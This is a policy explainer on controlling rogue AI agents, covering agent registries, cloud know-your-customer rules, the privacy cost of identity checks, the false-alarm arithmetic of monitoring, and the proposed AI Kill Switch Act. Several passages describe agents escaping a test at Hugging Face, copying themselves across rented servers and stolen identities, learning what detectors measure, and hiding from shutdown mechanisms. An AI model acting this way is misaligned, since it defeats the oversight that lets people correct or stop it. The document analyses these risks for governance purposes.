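| Design by Hadfield and colleagues | Agents and their principals | Independent registries, with sensitive data in escrow | Proposal |
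| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents | The FTC holds registrations, and agents keep records of their actions | Introduced in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's own systems | Each organisation | Introduced in the House |
| Estonia's agent code | One code per person at first | The state | Approved by the cabinet, needs a vote in parliament |
| China's algorithm filings | Companies' algorithms | The Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes part of them | In force |
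| EU database | High-risk AI systems | Mainly the European Commission | In law, with a delay proposed |

### Agents that never register

An ownerless agent couldn't register under the design from Hadfield and colleagues, because every identifier has to lead to a principal. Warner's draft covers only agents that a user has authorised. Supporters of registration can reply that an agent's absence from the register is itself a warning sign, just as police know to stop a car without licence plates even if they don't know who owns it. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks, for example, could refuse agents without identifiers from trusted deployers.

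The strength of this signal depends on how many honest agents register. Suppose that one in every 1,000 agents contacting a business is rogue, and that rogue agents never register. If 30% of honest agents don't register either, the business will see about 300 honest unregistered agents for every rogue one, and refusing them all would turn away a lot of customers. If only 1% of honest agents are unregistered, it will see about ten for every rogue one, and at 0.1%, about one. The signal is therefore weak while registration is voluntary and uncommon, which gives governments a reason to make it compulsory. Compulsory registration would also give whoever ran the register much more power over ordinary users, since people whose agents lost their identifiers could be shut out of many services.

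If ownerless agents can't register, the lawful ones look the same as the criminal ones. Ball's plan avoids this by giving ownerless agents identifiers too.

The comparison with cars also depends on businesses being able to recognise an agent. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report from the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that figure includes simple programs such as search engine crawlers. An agent could also use a website the way a person would. To keep unregistered agents out, a business might then have to ask its human visitors to prove that they are human.

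Some rogue agents might register anyway. An agent could steal another's identifier or pay someone to pose as its principal. The principal could also be a shell company. Argentina's Congress is considering a type of company that humans would own but only agents would run, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. If an identifier led to a company like that, investigators would still have to find the people who owned it.

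An unregistered agent also needs only one cloud company and one payment provider that will serve it without checking. Hadfield and colleagues warn that if banks turn agents away, the agents may switch to cryptocurrencies, where nobody can reverse a payment.

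## How would compute licensing and customer checks work, and would they notice a rogue agent?

Compute licensing would put rules on cloud companies and chip sellers, and sometimes on developers who use a lot of compute. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would also require sellers to verify a customer's identity before serving them. Most rules and proposals focus on companies that train powerful new models, or on foreign rivals who want American chips. An ownerless agent might never train a model and could instead run one that somebody else had trained, on the sort of server that many small companies rent.

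### Why governments can control compute

Compute is easier to control than model weights for four reasons. Large data centres can be detected because they need big buildings and a lot of cooling and electricity. Suppliers can refuse to let someone use compute. Compute can be counted, in chips or in hours of use. And very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

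*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that compute is even easier to count and cut off when chips are rented. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they already know how much each customer uses. They can also end a rental at any moment, whereas a government can't recall a chip after letting a company export it.

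These properties are much more useful against a large training project than against one agent. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. The range is wide even though such buildings are hard to hide. A server with eight advanced chips could run a large open-weight model on roughly 10 kilowatts, a thousandth as much power, so nobody would find it by looking at electricity bills. The cloud company renting out the server could still count the hours used and switch it off, but it would need a reason to suspect that customer.

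### Licences, registers and customer checks

Export licences control who can buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications for some of them, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include know-your-customer (KYC) checks and safeguards on remote access.

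The US has abandoned two attempts to extend licensing to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into three tiers and given many of them a quota, equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required its approval for advanced AI chip exports worldwide, as PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) reports.

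A chip register, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want, could expose smuggling by showing inspectors where each chip should be. But it would name the company that owns each chip, which is usually not the customer renting it.

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to train a model using more than a set number of operations (basic calculations). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only required developers to report training above it. With licensing, an official could also refuse permission or demand safety tests first. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies could act as a checkpoint for such rules, because developers who rent chips have to go through them.

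A KYC check could support any of these licences. A government could also use one on its own to learn who is using a lot of compute before deciding whether to restrict them.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. They borrowed the idea from banking, and Microsoft had already called for something similar. They were mainly concerned that China could rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy, and that the US government might not find out about dangerous advances in AI.

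They suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which they estimated was worth around $50 million. Only a handful of models had needed that much. A cloud company would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

To pass a customer check, a company would have to prove that it was legally incorporated, name its directors and owners, and say roughly what it wanted the compute for. The cloud company would verify this against government records and watch for changes, such as a customer seeming to train a model after asking for compute to run one. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models usually need.

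A developer could try to avoid the check by splitting a project among several cloud companies or hiding behind shell companies. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to compare their customer lists. They suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. This would catch a customer who gave both companies the same details, but not an agent that used a different stolen identity with each one.

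The cloud company wouldn't need to read its customers' code or data, which is good for privacy but makes a customer's stated purpose hard to verify. Some cloud services are built so that even their operator can't see what a customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how a customer's chips are connected and at patterns in network traffic, which may help to distinguish training a model from running one.

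Egan and Heim say the scheme would not cover every model that malicious people develop or use, since some less advanced models have already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or helped with cyberattacks. They argue against lowering the threshold to cover all models, because this "would capture too much information to be useful" and burden the industry. They also leave the compute used to run models outside the scope of their paper.

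In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more compute, perhaps to copy itself, and they say suppliers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Their main scheme wouldn't check this for a worm that rented a few servers, because it would stay far below the threshold. But they also suggest adding a lighter identity check for all cloud customers, which could affect an agent that rents little compute.

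### The cloud-customer rule that the US proposed in 2024

The United States came fairly close to adopting a lighter check. In January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose one because foreign hackers were renting American servers and quickly replacing any they lost. When the department first asked for comments later that year, it learned that cloud companies had no standard questions for new customers. They normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, and an agent might be able to supply both.

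In January 2024, the department published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement came from Biden's executive order.

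The identity check had no minimum amount of compute, and even free trials counted. The text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* sets out what a foreign customer would have to provide before opening an account:

- A name, an address and the places where the customer would use the service.
- The source of payment, which could be a cryptocurrency wallet.
- An email address and telephone number.
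- The names of the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control.

Cloud companies would log the internet addresses from which customers managed their accounts, and keep customer records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. They would need procedures for refusing or closing an account when they couldn't establish who the customer was. If the government found that a foreign customer had repeatedly used American servers for cyberattacks, or that a country had many such customers, it could restrict or ban their accounts. Lawfare adds that the reports on model training would have covered the customer's security, including breaches that might have let someone steal the model's weights.

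This rule would have hindered an ownerless agent more than a threshold for training would. An agent isn't legally an "individual or entity", so it couldn't have opened an account without lying about what it was. Claiming to be American wouldn't have been enough, because cloud companies would have had to make reasonable efforts to check. A rule about foreigners would therefore have required some checking of every customer.

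Industry groups thought the proposal was far too broad. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of cloud infrastructure included services that speed up websites, relay internet traffic or look up domain names. None of these would be much use for running a large model. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained of "fatal flaws in design" and said there was little evidence that the rule would work.

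In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, doubted that the checks would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into the networks of American infrastructure. The group used valid accounts and went unnoticed for a long time. ITIF also feared that paperwork would take staff away from finding real attacks. A capable rogue agent could likewise take over an honest customer's account, and a check on that customer would find nothing wrong.

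The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department has completed or formally withdrawn it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. His own 2021 order could still support the identity checks.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

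The Commerce Department did act on cloud computing in November 2026, but for a different reason. Since 2009 it had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia, for example. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the new rule narrows this exception.

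The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres that provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to such a data centre, knowing what it will use them for, needs a licence. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

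It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement if the exporter files reports. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work together as one. This measures how fast the chips can work, while a training threshold measures the total work they have done. The old quota of 790 million units equalled about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 units each. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

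The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to the companies concerned have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence.

The rule is meant to stop foreign rivals from getting around the limits on chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it that way, and the rule itself refers to weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. An ownerless agent on one server would use about 1% of the threshold. It also wouldn't have a headquarters or a parent company, so it isn't clear how the rule would apply to it at any size.

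Even so, the rule could make later controls easier to introduce. Data centres in many countries now have a reason to investigate who owns their customers, and the US government has shown that it will regulate the rental of chips as well as their sale. A future government worried about agents could lower the threshold or extend the rule to customers from every country, which would mean many more checks on ordinary customers.

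### Why a training threshold can't see one agent

Suppose an agent rents a server with eight advanced chips, and that each chip achieves about 40% of its advertised speed, which is realistic for demanding AI work. Together they perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second. The time the server would need to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 3.1 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 990 years

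If Egan and Heim's warning system were set to this threshold, the cloud company would get its first alert after about 495 years. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take the server 99 years.

In fact, the agent would never reach either threshold, because these rules count only the operations used to train a model, and that training was finished before the agent existed. A rule could also count the operations used to run models. But the server performs only about 8 × 10^21 operations in a month, so a rule that covered it within that time would need a threshold about 12,000 times lower than 10^26. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, took nearly 40 times as many operations as the server performs in a month.

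A large population of agents would be easier to notice only if somebody added up its computing use. A thousand servers would perform 10^26 operations in about a year, but if they were spread over hundreds of accounts at different companies, each company would see only a few small customers.

Training thresholds could still help a government find the developer of a dangerous model before anyone releases the weights, which might prevent some ownerless agents from existing. They can't do anything about models people have already downloaded.

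### What a rule for running models would have to watch

A cloud company would have to monitor small customers to notice a rogue agent. It could look for accounts that run a model day and night, seem to have been opened by software without human help, or share a source of money with many other new accounts. It could also look for customers that keep adding servers as their income grows.

Honest customers do most of these things too. A company with a customer service chatbot runs a model day and night, and many businesses use software that automatically rents extra servers when demand rises. An agent that was copying itself might therefore look like a fast-growing start-up.

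The number of customers under watch would also be much larger. Suppose that a country's cloud companies rent out a million advanced chips, a round number that makes the arithmetic easy. If every customer rented just enough chips to reach a threshold, the most customers it could cover would be as follows:

| What the rule looks for | Chips a customer would need | Most customers it could cover |
|---|---|---|
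| A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days | About 32,000 | 31 |
| Any customer above the November 2026 threshold | About 760 | About 1,300 |
| Any customer with one eight-chip server | 8 | 125,000 |
| Any customer with one chip | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The real numbers would be lower in each row because some customers rent far more than the minimum. But Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either very little compute or a huge amount, which makes it easy to set a threshold that catches large developers and exempts nearly everyone else. A rule aimed at agents would have to cover the many customers who use very little.

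Monitoring this many accounts would produce many false alarms. If 100 of the 125,000 customers with one server were rogue agents, and a monitoring system flagged all of them along with 1% of honest customers, investigators would have about 1,250 honest customers to clear. They might manage that once, but the work would be harder to justify if it had to be repeated every week, or if only one customer was a rogue agent.

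Supporters have a better argument for checking identities when customers open accounts, because this could work even if nobody ever noticed an agent. An agent that ran 1,000 servers from one account under a false identity could lose them all at once if the cloud company became suspicious. Spreading them over 1,000 accounts would be safer, but the agent would need 1,000 identities that passed the check. Getting each one would take money or effort, which would slow the agent's copying. The benefit depends on how cheap false identities are and on whether cloud companies in other countries make the same checks.

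Identity checks are much less helpful against rogue agents that have owners. A cloud company that had checked OpenAI's identity before the Hugging Face attack would have found a well-known business with a good reason to use a lot of compute. If such an agent rents servers elsewhere in its company's name, the customer records could still help investigators trace it afterwards.

Some agents wouldn't need to rent advanced chips. An OpenClaw agent, for example, pays a model provider, and to catch it that provider would also have to check its customers, including people who pay a few dollars a month to use a chatbot.

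## Would identifying agents mean identifying and watching people?

Customer checks at cloud companies would mostly affect people who rent servers. Rules against unregistered agents could affect anyone who visits a website, because websites often can't tell an agent from a person.

### How checks on agents reach people

Suppose a law required ticket sellers to refuse unregistered agents. A registered agent could identify itself with a digital signature. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms. But a visitor without a signature could be either an unregistered agent or a person with an ordinary browser. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant booking concert tickets and a human doing it by hand. To obey the law, the seller would have to test every visitor without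 a signature, including nearly all of its human customers.

Online puzzles are a poor test because capable agents can solve many of them. The seller would probably want something harder to fake, such as an account tied to a phone number or an identity document. Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing automated traffic and so has an interest in the problem, expects that if sites can't keep out unwanted automated visitors, some will demand an account before showing any content or tie access to a stable identifier. A legal duty to refuse unregistered agents would give sites an even stronger reason to do this.

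People who use registered agents would become identifiable in another way, because registration links each agent to its principal. The separate identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would stop businesses from matching their records with each other's, but the registry could still match them, and so could anyone able to hack it or force it to hand over its data.

An agent's logs would reveal much more than its identifier would. Chan and colleagues note that an outside service sees only the part of an agent's work that concerns it, while the deployer generally has access to everything. If someone's agent reads about a symptom, books a clinic appointment and orders a test kit, the clinic learns about the appointment and the shop about the test kit. The deployer could have a record of all of it, including anything the person told the agent about why they were worried. Some deployers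 might keep these records anyway, but a legal duty to keep them would stop more careful companies from deleting them.

How far the checks spread depends on which businesses have to refuse unregistered agents. If only sellers of large amounts of compute had to do so, ordinary browsing could stay as it is. A ticket seller can limit purchases per payment card without asking whether the buyer is human. Cloudflare prefers judging visitors by their behaviour like this, because sites welcome some bots and want to block some people. Judging behaviour wouldn't satisfy a law that required every site to keep unregistered agents out.

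### Age checks and network identities

Governments are already adding checks to the internet for reasons unrelated to rogue AI, mainly to protect children. At least 27 US states require age verification for online pornography, according to *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by AVPA, the age-verification industry's trade association. Louisiana's law was the first, in January 2023. Users usually upload a government ID, have another company check public or transaction records, or, under the newest laws, rely on an age signal from their device, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (2026).

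The US Supreme Court cleared the way for these laws in 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. According to Vance (2026), the ruling means states can require proof of age for material that is obscene to minors, and courts should judge these requirements by "intermediate scrutiny", a less demanding test than they apply to most restrictions on what people may say or read. The case was about viewing pornography, so it doesn't settle whether a state could demand identification from people who want to post political opinions.

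In October 2026, two federal appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia to start enforcing age limits on social media. Mullin (2026), in *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*, warns that adults will face more demands to prove their age to keep using the same services. Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed both laws.

New York and California will follow in January 2027, when platforms there must confirm that users are adults before showing them algorithmic feeds or sending late-night notifications. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026) explains that New Yorkers who don't confirm their age can still see posts from accounts they follow, in a set order. New York also limits the data that platforms can keep from the checks and requires them to offer a way to confirm age without government ID.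 People can still be anonymous under these rules, but it is less convenient.

Other countries have gone further. In late 2025, Australia banned under-16s from having accounts on ten large platforms, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps to comply, according to Techdirt's *age verification* coverage. The *Report on the use of age assurance* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that users in Britain completed over 69 million age checks on a sample of 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Some people avoided the checks by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. The UK government cites an Ofcom estimate that daily use of VPN apps temporarily doubled, to about 1.5 million people. In June 2026, the government announced that it would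 also stop platforms from serving under-16s.

China has a more general system. Its Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for many online services since 2017. Rules for a national network identity, issued by the Ministry of Public Security and five other government bodies, took effect in July 2025. People who sign up give the state their identity document and a face scan, and receive a "network number" and a digital certificate to use on websites and apps. State media reported about six million users that May. Participation is officially voluntary, and the stated aim is to stop companies from collecting so much personal information. Websites may learn less about their users this way, but a central state service can learn which websites each person uses, and critics fear that people will eventually be unable to manage without the network identity.

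None of these measures would reliably stop a rogue agent, which could borrow an adult's account or steal someone's documents. But they make it easier to check for agents later, because a site that already asks visitors to prove their age could also ask them to prove they are human. Cloudflare warns that systems that let people prove one attribute can grow into systems that require them to prove others.

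The checks also create records for thieves to steal. In September 2026, hackers were found to have had access to a verification company's scans of driving licences for more than a year. Techdirt's *age assurance* coverage puts the number of scans at 153 million, with 400,000 more appearing on the day the breach became public. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating* argues that every method of checking age links people's offline identities to what they do online. That is a fair description of uploading a driving licence, but "every method" goes a little too far. Guessing someone's age from a photograph doesn't necessarily reveal their name, and cryptographic credentials may be able to prove that a visitor is human or an adult without revealing who they are.

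### Telling apart the people behind one agent

Website owners have their own reasons to want more information about the people behind agents. Many consumer agents run on a company's servers, so requests from thousands of customers may seem to come from one source. If one customer uses an agent to commit fraud and a site blocks the whole service, it also blocks customers who did nothing wrong, such as the people in Cloudflare's example who just want to order pizza.

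Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a November position paper on this problem, lists 14 difficulties that agents cause for websites and sets out a four-level scale for how much a site knows about a user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites used to be able to turn away visitors who came through an intermediary and ask them to connect directly. Cloudflare thinks this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. It wants open standards that let an agent prove what it is and whom it works for. It has announced a coalition to develop them but has not named its members.

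In the meantime, Cloudflare offers its customers a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a code calculated from other data, such as an account name, and the same data always produces the same code. A site can therefore recognise and block one troublesome user behind a shared agent without learning the person's name, which is much fairer than blocking everyone. The code also lets the site recognise all its other users when they return, including those who have done nothing wrong. As with agent identifiers, a separate code for each site would make it harder for sites to combine their records.

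Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. On most of the web today, anyone can visit a site without permission or a name, but someone the site blocks can return with a new account. "Log in with" buttons make users accountable, but let another company see which sites they visit. Combining anonymity with accountability would probably require somebody to set and enforce common rules, and Cloudflare says no widely deployed system combines the two for users yet. Agent registration would involve the same choice, and governments that want to trace rogue agents quickly will be tempted to give up anonymity.

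### Where Ball draws the line

People have long used anonymity to criticise those who could punish them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's fine for handing out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. The Court noted that writers might stay anonymous because they fear retaliation or because they want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it.

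South Korea took the opposite approach in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the law the next year, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. This suggests that identity rules can burden law-abiding speakers without doing much to stop lawbreakers. Those lawbreakers were people, though, and an AI agent without an owner might find it harder to obtain an identity.

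In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that a society without anonymous speech doesn't really have freedom of expression. He would therefore allow anonymous social media accounts, perhaps while letting readers know that a human created them. He would not let people rent large-scale computing or order synthetic DNA anonymously. The distinction is reasonable because almost everyone needs to be able to speak, while few people need a thousand AI chips and someone who has them can do much more damage.

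The line between identifying agents and identifying people is less clear when agents speak for people. Ball also wants everyone who deals with an agent to be able to see who owns it. Suppose a nurse asks her agent to write and post on a public forum about unsafe conditions at her hospital. If the forum could see who owned the agent, she would lose her anonymity by using it. Ball could exempt posting from the rule, but then the forum would struggle to tell her agent from an ownerless one posting scams. A credential showing that a person was responsible for the post would help, unless people sold or lent theirs.

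Even if the forum never learned the nurse's name, the company running the agent might know it. If that company had to verify its customers and keep logs, a court could order it to reveal who was behind the post. She could avoid this by writing the post herself or running a small model on her own laptop. Those options are reasonable for her, but less so for someone who relies on an assistant because they have a disability or don't write the language well.

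Agents also let one person speak through thousands of accounts that appear to be different people. Running a campaign on that scale would need a lot of computing power, so a rule based on the amount of compute used could identify the organiser without identifying the nurse.

Ball's distinction therefore works best when people must identify themselves based on how much compute they use, whether or not they use an agent. But a rogue agent on a single server would also fall below a high threshold. If a government lowered the threshold enough to include that agent, it would come much closer to identifying everyone who uses AI to write.

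### How many alarms would be false?

Registering every agent wouldn't show which ones were rogue, because a registered agent can start misbehaving at any time. Authorities or deployers would have to monitor what agents do, and most of the agents they monitored would not be rogue.

Suppose there are 100 million agents and 1,000 of them are rogue. A detector catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 990 agents and wrongly flag about 100,000, so the share of alarms that are correct would be:

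990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

The detector raises about 100 false alarms for every correct one because honest agents are so much more common than rogue ones, even though it rarely misjudges any one agent. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest agent in 100,000. If it ran every day and its mistakes were random, an honest agent would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, whose agents do something unusual but harmless.

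Supporters of monitoring can reply that nobody has to treat every alarm as proof. Investigators could rank the alarms by how much damage the agent might do, then run a second test on those they had flagged. Suppose this test catches 95% of the remaining rogue agents. Its value depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first one:

| Test | Rogue agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
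|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 990 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| With a second test that wrongly flags 1% of the honest agents left | About 940 | About 1,000 | About 48% |
| With a second test that wrongly flags 20% of them, because it looks for similar signs | About 940 | About 20,000 | About 4% |

Companies already use two-stage tests for simpler problems. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes a Cloudflare tool that looks for unusual spending by people and agents. It first picks out sessions that cost more than twice an account's usual upper range over the previous 30 days, then excludes small jumps by light users. Both tests measure cost, so they could both flag a legitimate but expensive project. Rogue agents would be harder to detect, because a capable agent might learn what the tests measure and change its behaviour.

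Rogue agents may also be easier to find if they work together. Finding one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have led investigators to many of the others. In the example above, checking about 100 alarms at random would turn up one rogue agent on average. If all 1,000 belonged to one group, finding that agent might be enough to expose the group, but if they acted separately, investigators would still have 999 to find.

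The second test raises its own privacy problem, because an investigator may need to know what an agent's user asked for to decide whether a strange purchase is innocent. With 100,000 false alarms, that could mean examining the private requests of up to 100,000 innocent people. Software could do most of the reading, but somebody would first have to collect or keep records for all 100 million agents.

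The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. Most people could accept an occasional mistake if a bank holds a suspicious payment for ten minutes while it runs another check. But if an alarm automatically cancels an agent's identifier, the same detector could cut 100,000 honest users off from every business that requires an identifier.

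## Who could order an AI system switched off, and what happened when a government did?

Cancelling an agent's identifier makes it harder for the agent to do business, but only whoever runs the agent can stop it. A shutdown order is a government order to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system. The United States has no law specifically for such orders. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to withdraw them worldwide. The following month, two members of Congress proposed a power specifically for ordering shutdowns.

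### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would cover an AI system only if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The system's company would also have to be running it, offering it to others as an online service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Probably only a handful of companies would meet these conditions.

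Read literally, the revenue test excludes a model in its first months, because the model had no revenue the year before. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

Each company would have to keep the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
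- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the whole system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The Secretary would also have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

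- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt. It is also very broad, and some of METR's dozens of incidents, which involved all the major AI companies, might well qualify.

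An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for orders. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

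### Which systems the bill would reach

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and to the dispute over Anthropic's models. The bill fits neither very well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". DHS could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they had broken out, but the bill doesn't settle this, because it says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment and leaves other structured testing undefined. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit.

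The bill reaches models that a company runs on machines it controls. It wouldn't reach an ownerless agent running its own copy of an open-weight model on rented servers, because the developer that published the weights couldn't switch off that copy. If an OpenClaw agent paid a large provider for access to a model, DHS could order the provider to suspend the agent's account, or every account with the same pattern of use. The agent might then move to a smaller provider that the bill doesn't cover.

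Bill Gates thinks mandatory monitoring is a better priority than shutdown. He said that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since OpenAI had a working off switch but noticed the problem late. Supporters of the bill reply that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut its system down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants Congress to act before a crisis forces it to.

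In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to lead their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. Giella reports that the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, in September. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

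### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest and most powerful models in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get the model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

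The letter said that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models within hours. Its other models stayed online.

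An order limited to foreigners therefore also cut off Americans. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving the Americans. Orders like this give AI companies a reason to collect identity documents from all their users.

The government had said ten days earlier that it didn't want this kind of control. Its executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

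Allied governments lost access too, and many had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling", because the same administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country relying on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight".

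### Two accounts of the jailbreak

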